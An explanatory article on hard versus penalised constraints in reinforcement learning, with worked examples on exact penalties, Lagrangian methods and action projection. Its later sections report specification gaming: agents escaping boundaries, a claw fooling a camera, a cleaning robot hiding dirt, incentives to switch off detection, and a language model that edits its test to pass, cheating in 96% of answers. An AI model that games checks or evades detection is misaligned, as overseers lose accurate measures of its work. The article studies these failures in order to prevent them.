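# Hard action constraints and penalised constraints in reinforcement learning

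## Policies, rewards and two places to put a limit

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to make a series of decisions. The program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and changes its behaviour to raise later scores. Most practical tasks also have limits, such as the maximum torque of a robot's motor, the maximum dose of a drug, or the range of temperatures that people in an office will tolerate. A designer can impose such a limit as a *penalised constraint*, by subtracting points from the score whenever the program breaks it, or as a *hard constraint*, by arranging the program's output so that no action beyond the limit ever takes effect.

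### How an agent learns

The program that makes decisions is the *agent*, and whatever it acts on is its *environment*. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes their interaction as a loop. At each step the agent receives the *state* s, a description of the situation, and picks an *action* a. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a *reward* r, a single number. The rule that turns states into actions is the *policy*. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a run, usually discounted so that a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ, for some γ between 0 and 1. The aim of training is to find a policy with the highest expected return, J.

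In current systems the policy is a neural network with adjustable parameters θ. Training changes these parameters a little at a time in the direction in which the expected return rises most steeply:

θ ← θ + α ∇J(θ)

Here ∇J(θ), the *gradient*, lists the slope of J with respect to each parameter, and α, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. This procedure is called *gradient ascent*. The agent has no formula for the environment, so it has to estimate the slopes from experience. For this purpose, many algorithms train a second network, the *critic*, to predict the return that follows from a state, or from a state and an action together. The prediction for a state and an action is usually written Q(s, a).

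OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of its reinforcement learning tutorial, gives the standard forms of deterministic and random policies. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, a = μ(s). A random policy assigns each state a probability distribution over actions and draws from it. Where actions are continuous quantities such as torques, the usual choice is a Gaussian policy, in which the network outputs a mean μ(s) and the agent adds noise to it. The action is then a = μ(s) + σz, where z is a standard normal draw and σ sets the spread.

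The two kinds of policy learn from different signals. For a deterministic policy with one action and one parameter, the gradient is

∇J = E[ ∂Q/∂a · ∂μ/∂θ ]

where E stands for the average over the states that the agent visits. The critic supplies the left factor, an estimate of how the return would change if the action were slightly larger, and the network supplies the right one, the effect of the parameter on the action. A Gaussian policy does not need the critic's slope. Its gradient is

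∇J = E[ Ψ · ∂ log π(a|s)/∂θ ]

where π(a|s) is the probability density of the action that the agent drew and Ψ measures how well that action turned out, commonly in comparison with what the critic expected. For the mean of a Gaussian the derivative of log π is (a − μ)/σ². A draw above the mean that does better than expected therefore pulls the mean up, and a draw above the mean that does worse pushes it down. In both cases the signal depends on an intact link between what the network outputs and what the environment returns. A limit that intervenes between the two can damage that link.

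### One number to choose

A very small task is enough to follow most of what comes later. It has one state and lasts one step, so the return is simply the reward. The agent chooses one number a, the limit is a ≤ 1, and the reward is

r(a) = 4a − a²/2

The slope of this reward is 4 − a, so the reward rises until a = 4, where it reaches 8. At the limit, a = 1, the reward is only 3.5 and is still rising by 3 per unit of a, a rate economists would call the shadow price of the limit. A deterministic policy for this task has a single parameter, θ, and sets a = θ. Starting from 0 with a learning rate of 0.25, gradient ascent moves a to 1, then 1.75, then about 2.31, and on towards 4. The second update crosses the limit because the reward does not include it.

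Suppose instead that the reward is −(a − 0.5)², which is highest at a = 0.5, inside the limit. A deterministic policy that has converged to this action never reaches the limit. A Gaussian policy with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5 still exceeds the limit of 1 on about 16% of its draws. Noise alone causes these violations, since the reward does not favour actions above the limit.

### The action or its outcome

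The limit a ≤ 1 applies to the action itself, so a designer can check it before the agent acts. *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* (Kasaura, Miura and colleagues, 2023) gives the torque and power limits of robots as typical cases. Other limits apply to the action's effects and are harder to impose in advance.

Building control shows the difference. Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026), in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, study controllers that set the airflow and heating in each zone of a building. The requirement is that the temperature of every zone stays within a comfort band. A valve position is neither warm nor cold, so a designer who wants to turn this requirement into a limit on the action needs a model that predicts the next temperature. Chen and colleagues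 use a simple heat balance,

T′ = (T + d + k(G·Tₛ + H)) / (1 + kG)

where T is the present temperature, T′ the next one, d the zone's own drift, k its response to heating, G the airflow, Tₛ the temperature of the supplied air and H the heat from the coil. Multiplying through by 1 + kG turns the requirement that T′ be at least ℓ into

ℓ(1 + kG) ≤ T + d + k(G·Tₛ + H)

For a given supply temperature, this inequality is linear in G and H, and so is the matching one for the upper end of the band. Together with the physical bounds of the equipment, they define a polygon of permitted pairs of airflow and heat. The controller can now enforce a requirement on the *predicted* temperature as a limit on its action, but the actual temperature may differ from the prediction.

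The same gap appears in *Chance-Constrained Inspection Viewpoint Sequencing for On-Orbit Servicing via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where a spacecraft inspects an object by moving between viewpoints around it. Before each choice, the software removes every viewpoint whose planned manoeuvre needs more fuel than the craft has left. But actual consumption typically differs from the plan by a few percent, because the craft executes its manoeuvres imperfectly. In the small task, an equivalent error of 3% would turn an action of exactly 1 into an outcome of 1.03.

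Delay is a further complication. A car heading for a wall may not have hit it yet when braking can no longer prevent a crash, so a rule that checks only the present distance acts too late. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant et al., 2025) therefore defines an action as safe only if some policy exists that can satisfy the constraints at all later steps. Checking this takes much more computation than checking a bound on torque.

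### Every step or on average

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common ways to write a safety constraint. One of the most popular limits the expected total of some cost over a run. One of the strictest requires the cost to stay under its threshold at every step with probability 1. In the small task, an agent that executes 0.5, 0.5 and 2 averages exactly 1, so it satisfies a limit of 1 on the average, but the action of 2 breaks the same limit applied to each step.

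Whether a limit should be cumulative or stepwise depends on the harm. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) treats total energy consumption as a cumulative constraint and accident avoidance as a stepwise one. Saving energy later makes up for earlier waste, but driving carefully after a collision does not undo it. The maximum dose in medical treatment, an example from *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), is also a stepwise limit, because one excessive dose can cause severe side effects whatever the average.

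A stepwise constraint can still allow individual actions over the limit if it bounds only the *expected* cost at each step, as in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*. For example, suppose the cost is the action itself and the limit is 1. A Gaussian policy with a mean of 1 satisfies the constraint at every step, but half of the actions it draws exceed the limit. Only a limit on each draw rules these out.

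Limits on probability also fall somewhere in between. A designer may require the chance of ever entering an unsafe state during a run to stay below, say, 1%. Wachi and colleagues point out that such a constraint is difficult to handle directly, and that one group of researchers replaced it with a bound on the expected *number* of unsafe steps. The replacement is conservative because the probability of at least one unsafe step never exceeds the expected number of them.

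Designers can also turn a limit on a whole run into a limit on each step. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) tracks the safety budget left in a run and, in the simplest version, divides it by the number of steps left. With a budget of 2 and ten steps left, no action may use more than 0.2. If the agent uses none of the budget in the first five steps, the allowance rises to 0.4. The total stays within the budget as long as every action stays within its allowance. However, the agent can no longer use most of its budget on an early step, even when that is where it would be most useful.

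### In the reward or between network and environment

A designer also chooses between a penalised and a hard constraint by deciding where in the loop the limit acts. This choice is easy to confuse with the other two because certain combinations are so common. Penalties naturally suit limits on totals and averages. If rewards and costs have the same discount, deducting λ from the reward per unit of cost lowers the return by λ times the total cost, so the deduction penalises the expected total. Limits on the output naturally suit constraints on single actions at single steps.

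The combinations are not compulsory, though. Chen and colleagues treat the same temperature requirement as a penalty in some controllers and as a limit on the output in others. *Chance-Constrained Inspection Viewpoint Sequencing for On-Orbit Servicing via Safe Reinforcement Learning* applies both treatments to a spacecraft at once. It handles planned fuel use by limiting the available choices, and the risk of entering a forbidden zone with a penalty whose weight the training procedure adjusts.

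The *feasible set* C(s) contains the actions that the limit permits in state s. In the small task, these are all numbers up to and including 1. The *raw action* is the policy network's output, and the *executed action* is what reaches the environment. Under a penalised constraint the two actions are identical, and the network has to learn about the limit from the deductions. A hard constraint adds a step between them. In one common version, which Tomashevskiy uses, this step leaves a raw action unchanged if it belongs to C(s) and otherwise replaces it with an action that does. The executed action then lies in C(s) whatever the network's parameters are, provided that C(s) contains at least one action and the substitution works correctly.

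A penalty of w for each unit above the limit lets a raw action of 2 reach the environment unchanged, where it earns 4·2 − 2²/2 = 6, minus w for being one unit over. If a hard constraint substitutes the nearest permitted value instead, the environment receives an action of 1 and the reward is 4·1 − 1²/2 = 3.5.

The substitution matters most at the start of training, before the network has learned anything. *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes infeasible raw actions as typical at that stage. Kasaura and colleagues stress that on real equipment every action should satisfy the constraints throughout training. A penalty cannot guarantee this, because the agent has to break the limit to learn how large the penalty is.

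Markgraf and colleagues distinguish two ways designers can treat the extra step. They can count the substitution as part of the environment, so that the agent trains on its raw actions and learns about the corrections only through the rewards that follow. Or they can count it as part of the policy, so that the training procedure computes gradients through it. A given raw action leads to the same executed action in both cases, but the learning signal may differ.

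Gradient ascent increases whatever objective the designer specifies, so both treatments have to hold under that optimisation. A penalty leaves the forbidden actions available but deducts reward for them, so it works only if the deduction is large enough and tracks the harm. A hard constraint removes the forbidden actions, but raw actions of 2, 3 and 4 now all execute as 1 and earn 3.5, so the network can no longer learn from the rewards which of them is closest to the limit. Which treatment holds under optimisation, and how much does it impair learning?

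## A penalty puts a price on violation

With a penalty of w for each unit above the limit of 1, the agent in the small task maximises

P(a) = 4a − a²/2 − w·max(0, a − 1)

instead of the reward alone. Below the limit the charge is zero and the slope of P is 4 − a, as before. Above the limit the slope is 4 − a − w, which reaches zero at a = 4 − w. The best action is therefore

a = max(1, 4 − w)

With w = 2, the agent chooses a = 2. The reward of 6 minus the penalty of 2 leaves 4, which is more than the 3.5 it could get at the limit. With any w of 3 or more, it chooses a = 1.

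The threshold is 3 because that is the limit's shadow price, the rate at which the best reward rises as the limit is relaxed. Moving the limit from 1 to 1.1 raises the best reward from 3.5 to 3.795, or by almost 0.3. If the penalty per unit of violation is below 3, the agent violates the limit because it gains more reward than the penalty takes away.

### When a finite weight is enough

The small task is an instance of a general result. Suppose the problem is to maximise f(x) subject to g(x) ≤ b, and replace it with the unconstrained problem of maximising f(x) − κ·max(0, g(x) − b). *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) proves that the two problems have the same solutions if κ is greater than the shadow price λ*. The proof requires that f is concave, g is convex, and at least one point satisfies g(x) < b. A penalty with this property is called an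 *exact penalty*.

The small task illustrates the proof. With a penalty weight of exactly 3, the net reward is 4a − a²/2 − 3(a − 1) = 3 + a − a²/2, which peaks at a = 1 with a value of 3.5. Any action above 1 nets less than 3.5 at this weight, and even less at a higher one. The theorem requires a weight strictly above λ* because actions can tie at λ*. If the reward were simply 3a, for example, a weight of 3 would give all actions from 1 upwards the same net reward.

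If several limits share one weight, it has to exceed the largest of their shadow prices, as *A Path Algorithm for Constrained Estimation* (2011) notes. The same is true of a single limit that applies in many states. Suppose the small task had a second state with the reward 12a − a²/2. The slope at the limit would be 11 in that state, so with a weight of 5 the agent would stay at 1 in the first state but go to 7 in the second. *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (2025) deals with this by giving each time step and each limit its own weight.

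The shape of the penalty matters as well as its size. Under a quadratic penalty, w(a − 1)² for actions above 1, the best action is

a = (4 + 2w)/(1 + 2w)

This gives 1.6 for w = 2, 1.14 for w = 10 and 1.015 for w = 100, but never 1. The slope of the quadratic penalty is zero at the limit, so a small enough violation adds almost no penalty while the reward still rises by 3 per unit. A logarithmic barrier, which adds a multiple of log(1 − a) to the reward, keeps the agent below the limit instead. The penalty becomes infinite at the limit, and with a multiple of 0.1 the agent stops at about 0.967. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) uses the max(0, ·) form for this reason.

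A very large weight makes learning harder. With the quadratic penalty at w = 100 and a learning rate of 0.25, a single update from a = 1.2 sends the action to −8.1. *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (2021) describes a dilemma for quadratic penalties in general, where large weights lead to rapid oscillation and frequent violations, and small ones lead to serious violations throughout. The exact penalty also causes trouble, because the slope of the penalised objective jumps from 3 to 3 − w at the limit, so gradient ascent with a fixed step size keeps crossing the limit instead of settling on it.

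Zhang and colleagues find another drawback of large weights. Their algorithm uses the states that the old policy visited to estimate how a new policy would perform, and the worst-case error of this estimate grows in proportion to the weight. The weight therefore has to be above an unknown shadow price, but not far above it. In their experiments, rescaling the estimates to a standard size let one fixed weight work well across tasks.

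Exploration noise also raises the required weight. A Gaussian policy with a standard deviation of 0.5 incurs the penalty only on draws above 1, which are half of its draws when its mean is 1. At that point, a weight of 3 therefore produces an average downward gradient of only 1.5 on the mean, and the mean settles near 1.49. A weight of 6 is needed to bring the mean down to 1, and half of the draws still violate the limit.

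The conditions of the theorem rarely hold for neural networks. In a problem with finitely many states and actions, a policy can be described by the share of time it spends on each state and action, and both the return and the expected cost are linear in these shares. But they are generally neither concave nor convex in a network's parameters, so the theorem doesn't guarantee an exact penalty, although one can still work.

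### A price that training adjusts

A designer seldom knows the shadow price in advance, because computing it requires the constrained optimum. The *Lagrangian method* estimates the price during training. It replaces the fixed weight with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls "a learned price of constraint violation". For the small task the objective becomes

L(a, λ) = 4a − a²/2 − λ(a − 1)

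Unlike the exact penalty, the last term also pays the agent for staying below the limit. Training alternates between two updates:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(a − 1))

a ← a + α(4 − a − λ)

The upper line raises the penalty multiplier when the action exceeds the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, when the action is under the limit. The lower line is ordinary gradient ascent using the current multiplier. If both numbers start at 0, with α = 0.25 and η = 1, they change as follows.

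| Update | Price λ | Action a |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 2.13 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 1.84 |
| 7 | 4.27 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 3.95 | 0.53 |
| 11 | 3.00 | 0.64 |

By the fifth update the penalty weight λ is correct, but the action a is still far above the limit, so λ keeps rising to 4.27. This pushes the action down to 0.53 before λ falls again. Near the solution these swings shrink by about 13% per update, and the values settle at a = 1 and λ = 3.

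A neural network responds to a new penalty more slowly and less predictably than a single number does, so the swings can persist. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) explain the swings with control theory in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. The multiplier accumulates past violations, which makes it an *integral controller*, a type that tends to react late. Stooke and colleagues add a term for the current violation and another for its rate of change. In the small task, adding the current violation alone, so that the penalty per unit is λ + (a − 1) instead of λ, makes the swings shrink by about 29% per update.

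Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, compared twelve algorithms on nine simulated tasks, each with a limit of 25 on the average cost per run. PPO-Lagrangian, a standard Lagrangian algorithm, still exceeded the limit on four of the nine tasks, with final average costs between 22.0 and 30.5. Their own method raises the effective price as soon as a violation occurs, and raises it more where the cost responds weakly to changes in the policy. Its average cost ended below 25 on all nine tasks. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) instead uses a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them, and this method was also tested only in simulation.

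How much the swings matter depends on where training takes place. Milosevic and colleagues distinguish *safe exploration*, where the agent must respect the constraints throughout training, from *safe convergence*, where only the final policy must. A designer who trains in simulation may be able to tolerate some overshooting, but on a physical robot every overshoot is a real violation.

### An average is not a limit on each step

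Even when the Lagrangian method works as intended, it controls an average. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a theorem on what the method guarantees. The theorem assumes that some policy meets every requirement with a margin, that the quantities involved are bounded, that the agent's measurements of them are unbiased, and that in each period the agent follows a policy that is optimal for the current Lagrange multipliers. Under these assumptions, the long-run averages meet the requirements with probability 1, and the average reward comes within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where η is the step size of the multiplier updates and B bounds how far any single step can depart from its requirement. The theorem does not cover individual steps or the policy the agent has when training stops.

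A Lagrangian method can lower the mean safety cost somewhat while barely reducing the cost of the worst runs. In a simulated car-driving task in *Saute RL* (2022), a Lagrangian algorithm had a mean safety cost of 16.65 per run during training, but the worst tenth of runs had costs of about 51 or more, and the worst hundredth about 64 or more. An algorithm without a safety constraint had a mean of 19.88, and its corresponding thresholds were 52 and 68.

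A penalty can act on individual runs if the agent keeps track of what it has already spent. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, add the accumulated cost to the state. Whenever a run exceeds its budget, they deduct λ times its total cost from the return. They prove that an infinite λ is equivalent to forbidding every overrun, and that a finite one can keep the *probability* of an overrun below a chosen level p. It is sufficient that

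λ ≥ (Ψ* − Ψ̄)/(p·c)

where Ψ* is the best return without any constraint, Ψ̄ the best return when no run may exceed the budget, and c the budget. The small task has Ψ* = 8, Ψ̄ = 3.5 and c = 1, so a 1% chance of violation calls for a weight of 450. The bound is cautious, and a smaller weight may do. Still, 450 is a long way from the shadow price of 3, and large weights are exactly what makes learning unstable.

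Another option is to learn a separate multiplier for every state, because a limit that applies in every state can have a different optimal multiplier in each. With many states, a second network has to predict the multiplier λ from the state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that such a network makes the oscillation worse. One reason is that the network generalises, so learning a high multiplier near a hazard also raises the multipliers of neighbouring safe states.

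### What a weighted sum cannot find

The penalties so far apply only when a constraint is violated. Designers of machine-learning systems often use a simpler method, the *weighted sum*, which adds the constrained quantity itself to the objective with a fixed weight. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue that this is the wrong default when a requirement is non-negotiable. Their central example is to minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, for x between 0 and π/2. For ε = 0.5, the solution is x = π/6, the largest permitted value, because cos x falls as x grows. The minimum is about 0.866.

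The weighted sum is cos x + c·sin x. For every c ≥ 0 it is concave on the interval, so its minimum lies at one of the ends. The sum equals 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. When c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is twice the limit. When c is above 1, the minimum is at 0, where sin x is zero and the objective is higher than the limit requires. When c = 1, both ends are minima.

Setting the weight to the shadow price does not help either. At π/6 the shadow price is tan(π/6), or about 0.577. This weight makes the slope of the weighted sum zero at π/6, but the function is concave, so that point is its *maximum* and the correct solution becomes the worst one available.

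If the penalty applies only to the excess over 0.5, the function to minimise is cos x + c·max(0, sin x − 0.5). Up to π/6 the penalty is zero and the function falls to 0.866. Beyond π/6 the function is again concave, so the only other candidate for the minimum is π/2, where its value is c/2. The correct answer, π/6, is therefore the minimum once c/2 exceeds 0.866, or equivalently once c exceeds √3, about 1.73. This threshold is three times the local shadow price, because the shadow price measures the gain from a small violation, and a large violation here gains much more per unit.

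An exact penalty thus works where every weighted sum fails. Ramirez and colleagues do not dispute this, and say that their critique does not cover classical penalties on violations. But even when the penalised function has the right minimum, gradient descent may not find it. With c = 2, the global minimum is at π/6, but there is also a local minimum at π/2, and descent from any x above about 1.11 ends there.

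The plain Lagrangian method has trouble with the same example, because for any fixed multiplier it also minimises a weighted sum. Ramirez and colleagues report that it oscillates or gets stuck at an end of the interval. When they added a sufficiently strong term for the current violation, much as Stooke and colleagues do, it converged to the correct answer at every limit they tested. This term has the same effect as a quadratic penalty on the violation, which can turn the desired point into a local minimum.

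### When no combination of rewards is enough

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give an example from reinforcement learning. An agent moves between a base and two sites. From the base it must go to one of the sites, and from a site it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and should otherwise maximise its time at the base. One optimal policy is to toss a fair coin at every step, which gives each of the three places a third of the time.

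Suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 for each step at the base, λ₁ for each step at site 1 and λ₂ for each step at site 2. If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to the base at every opportunity and spends half of its time there, which leaves too little for the sites. If λ₁ is above 1 and larger than λ₂, the agent stays at site 1 forever. If λ₂ is above 1 and larger than λ₁, it stays at site 2. If both weights equal 1, every step earns the same reward, so every policy is optimal, including the coin-tossing policy and one that never leaves site 1. No choice of weights makes the policies that meet the requirements the only optimal ones.

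The cause applies beyond this example. An unconstrained problem of this kind always has an optimal deterministic policy, whereas a constrained problem may require a random one. So if a set of penalty weights makes a random policy optimal, some deterministic policy must be equally good under those weights.

Penalising the *shortfall* would remove the tie. If the agent lost more than 1 unit of reward for each unit of required time it failed to spend at a site, it would no longer gain by taking time from the sites. But the shortfall depends on the long-run average, so the designer cannot write this penalty as a fixed reward for each visit. The algorithm has to estimate the average and apply the penalty to that estimate, as Zhang and colleagues do with expected cost.

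Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead propose making the multipliers part of the state. During training, the agent learns what to do for every combination of multiplier values. During operation, the software continues to update the multipliers. A site's multiplier rises while the agent neglects the site and falls once the agent has visited it enough, so it tracks how much time the agent still needs to spend there. In the example, the agent switches between always staying at a site and always leaving it, which gives the right averages even though neither behaviour meets the requirements on its own.

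The ordinary Lagrangian method also alternates, but it has to relearn the policy each time the penalty weight changes. In their run of the example, the policy switched about 8,000 rollouts after the weight had crossed the threshold. They also tested their remedy on a larger task that required the agent to spend 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. All 100 test runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements. The remedy suits monitoring, where a late visit can make up for a missed one, but it would not suit a limit such as a maximum dose.

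### When a fixed penalty is the better choice

The case against fixed weights is partly about convenience. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier that had to assign an average probability of at least 70% to one class. They tried 20 fixed weights up to 100. A weight of 1 gave an average probability of 54%, and the next weight, 2.15, gave 75% with an accuracy of 74%. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for the multiplier, the Lagrangian method reached the target with 15 of them, at an accuracy of 84%. Its multiplier settled at 1.83, between those two fixed weights. They acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a suitable weight, so the experiment shows only that a fixed weight is harder to tune. In another of their tests, it took seven training runs to find a weight that removed half of a network's connections.

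They also concede several points in favour of fixed penalties. A single objective works with standard training software and needs no multipliers, and moderate tuning often gives an acceptable result. The constrained problem can be hard to solve because noisy estimates of the cost make the multiplier fluctuate, and the corrections that steady it add more settings to tune. A constraint that holds on the training data may fail on new data, although the same is true of a penalty.

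A penalty sometimes describes what the designer wants better than a hard constraint does, because some quantities have no clear threshold and others should be discouraged rather than forbidden. Comfort in a building, the requirement that Chen and colleagues study, could reasonably be either a preference or a contractual obligation. If it is a preference, a penalty is the more faithful description. Suppose that each unit above 1 in the small task does harm worth exactly 2. A penalty with w = 2 then leads the agent to a = 2, where the reward minus the harm is 4. Holding the agent to the limit would give 3.5, so the designer does better by allowing the violation.

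## How agents exploit a penalised constraint

Gradient ascent raises the net reward, so it favours any violation that gains more reward than the penalty takes away. When the penalty equals the harm, a designer has no reason to object if the agent incurs it, but designers also use penalties for things they want to prevent altogether. *Circumvention* means obtaining, with or without intent, what the designer wanted a constraint to prevent, whether by incurring the penalty, escaping the measurement or using a route that the constraint does not cover.

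### Paying the penalty

A weight that is high enough can become too low when the reward changes. In the small task, a weight of 4 keeps the agent at the limit because it exceeds the shadow price of 3. Suppose the designer doubles the reward to 8a − a², perhaps because the machine's goods now sell for twice as much, but leaves the weight at 4. The agent then moves to a = 2, where a reward of 12 minus a penalty of 4 leaves 8, compared with 7 at the limit.

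*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour in machine learning, most of them new and told by the researchers involved. In one, agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated space with no boundaries. The hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it, which won them every game. The researchers put walls around the space and also penalised agents for the distance they went outside it. The penalty alone might not have been enough, because a hider could still have run away and accepted the penalty in return for a certain win.

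In another account, agents that were supposed to learn to fight battles in the computer game StarCraft II learned instead to leave the area in which the training software controlled them. The game's built-in program then took over and fought well enough to earn the reward. The developers changed the boundary so that the built-in program no longer took over, rather than penalising agents for leaving. Dharna and colleagues chose their cases because they were surprising, so the collection shows that such behaviour happens but not how often.

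### Rare violations

A penalty is harder to set when violations happen by chance. Suppose one option gives a reward of 1 with probability 99% and breaks a rule with probability 1%, while the alternative gives no reward. With a penalty of M, the first option's expected reward is 0.99 − 0.01M, so the agent takes it whenever M is below 99. If the probability of a violation is 0.1%, the penalty has to exceed 999. A designer who does not know the probability cannot choose a finite penalty that is large enough for every case.

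Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a proposal for enforcing rules on software agents while they run, puts this in general form. A safe action earns 0. A risky action earns G with probability 1 − ε and otherwise breaks the rule at a penalty of M. The risky action has the higher expected reward whenever

ε < G/(G + M)

For any finite M, this inequality holds when ε is small enough. But if the designer knows ε before choosing M, any M above G(1 − ε)/ε makes the agent choose the safe action. The example is therefore an argument against fixing a penalty before ε is known, or using one penalty for many actions with different values of ε. Besanson makes a similarly narrow claim, and does not say that no reward function can represent a constraint.

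A penalty large enough to make a risky option unprofitable is still hard to learn from if it is rarely incurred. If the option has a 0.1% chance of a 2,000 penalty and otherwise gains 1, it loses about 1 per attempt on average. An agent would need about 4,000 attempts before the typical error in its estimate of that average was as small as the loss itself.

Besanson's alternative is to require that the probability of a violation be zero, which excludes the risky action however large G is. This removes the problem of choosing M, but an agent that learns about risks from experience still has to discover that the action is risky. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of a violation, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 attempts produce none. A bound of zero can also exclude every available action if each carries some small risk, as in driving.

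### Spending an average in one place

A limit on the average number of violations lets the agent choose when to break the rule. For example, a budget of 0.01 violations per step over 100 steps permits one violation. Suppose breaking the rule gains 0.1 on 99 of the steps and 50 on the remaining one. With a Lagrange multiplier between 0.1 and 50, the best policy breaks the rule only on the step where it gains 50, which uses the whole budget without exceeding it.

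The agent concentrates such a budget on the violation that earns the most reward, which may well also be the most harmful, even though the designer may have meant the budget to allow small slips spread over the run. If the budget limits the average over many runs, the agent can concentrate it even further. A policy that breaks the rule on all 100 steps of one run in a hundred, and never otherwise, has the same average as one that breaks it once in every run. Tuning the multiplier better does not help, because the agent already meets the constraint as written.

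### Escaping detection

A penalty applies only to violations that the designer's software detects. If the software detects a fraction d of them, a weight of w acts on average like a weight of w·d, so the agent can lower its expected penalty by reducing either detection or the violation itself. In the small task, a weight of 6 with full detection keeps the agent at the limit. If the software detects only a quarter of violations, the effective weight is 1.5 and the best action is 2.5.

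The agent earns 8 without a penalty and 3.5 at the limit, so it would give up to 4.5 units of reward to switch detection off altogether. Raising the penalty weight from 6 to 600 does not reduce this incentive.

Dharna and colleagues retell a case in which people watched a simulated robot claw on video, and their judgements of whether it was grasping an object served as its reward. The only camera showed the scene from one side, and the claw learned to move between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers added visual cues that made depth easier to judge. A penalty for dropping the object would have had the same weakness if it had relied on the same camera.

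Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, deliberately created a gap of this kind. A simulated cleaning robot has 40 steps on a grid of 25 cells, with four dirty cells and one that holds a bin. The robot can carry dirt to the bin, one piece at a time, or cover it with a rug. A sensor counts the floor cells that do not look dirty, from 20 at the start to a maximum of 24, while the true score counts only deliveries to the bin. Osei trained an agent for 500 episodes on the sensor's count, with some extra guidance towards the dirt and the bin. The trained agent covered two cells and made no deliveries, ending with a sensor count of 23.

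A second agent received a penalty of 2 each time it covered dirt, and again if it was still carrying dirt at the end. Covering a cell raised the sensor's count by 1, so after the penalty it lowered the agent's total reward by 1. This agent also reached a count of 23, but it covered nothing and delivered two of the four pieces. Hiding dirt from the sensor no longer helped because the penalty depended on the agent's actions, not on the sensor. In this small world, every cell that stops looking dirty without a delivery corresponds to exactly one penalised event.

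Osei describes the final policy as free of abandoned dirt, but the accounting for the same run includes one penalised event. Since the agent covered nothing, it must have been carrying a piece at the end. The cause may be poor navigation or discounting. Picking up dirt gives an immediate reward of 1, while the penalty of 2 arrives only on the last step. At Osei's discount of 0.95 per step, a penalty 14 or more steps away counts for less than 1, so picking up dirt early can increase the discounted return even if the agent never delivers it.

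The experiment is also weak evidence that the penalty itself works. It used a single layout, and the penalised agent trained for 300 more episodes than the unpenalised one. Demonstrations of honest cleaning made up half of each of the penalised agent's training batches. In an earlier version, the software gradually overwrote these demonstrations, and the agent's true score fell back towards that of the unpenalised agent. The penalty removed the reward for covering dirt, but the agent apparently needed the demonstrations to learn to deliver the dirt.

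### Penalties that teach inaction

A heavy penalty can also stop the agent from attempting the task. An untrained agent might succeed in 1% of its attempts, for a reward of 1, and break a rule in 30% of them, for a penalty of 1. An attempt is then worth −0.29 on average, while doing nothing is worth 0. With practice, the agent might succeed in 90% of attempts and break the rule in 2%, so that an attempt would be worth 0.88 on average, but it never gets that practice if it stops trying.

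An agent can also get a higher return by ending an episode early to avoid penalties. Suppose it expects a reward of 1 for finishing and a penalty of 0.1 on each of the 50 steps left. Continuing would give a total return of −4, so the agent does better by stopping at once.

Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, trained a language model to write mathematical proofs and found that it could learn to do nothing. When they penalised failed proof steps and rewarded nothing, success fell to almost zero in all three training runs, since a model that attempts nothing makes no errors. When they added a credit for useful steps, one run in three avoided this collapse. With training signals that included no penalty, the model kept attempting proofs in every run.

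Li and Shi found a similar collapse in simulated airline customer service. General rules, such as asking for confirmation before a consequential action, led the model to stop taking those actions. Rules derived from the airline's procedures avoided the collapse, but the average reward was no higher than without rules. They advise designers to penalise specific bad actions and never a lack of progress. They also recommend keeping the reward for the result as the main signal and rewarding the compliant action that should replace each forbidden one.

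### Penalties tied to a reliable check

Penalties nevertheless sharply reduced violations by language models in two studies from 2026. Both studies had the model produce several answers to the same task, then trained it on how each answer scored relative to the others.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses an arithmetic puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model receives the puzzle in one file and the test that decides its reward in another, and returns edited versions of both. It can therefore earn the reward by solving the puzzle or by cheating, for example by making the test accept every answer. The researchers first trained models on about 15,600 examples from a stronger model, including about 1.2% that cheated. After reinforcement learning, one of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheated in 96% of its answers.

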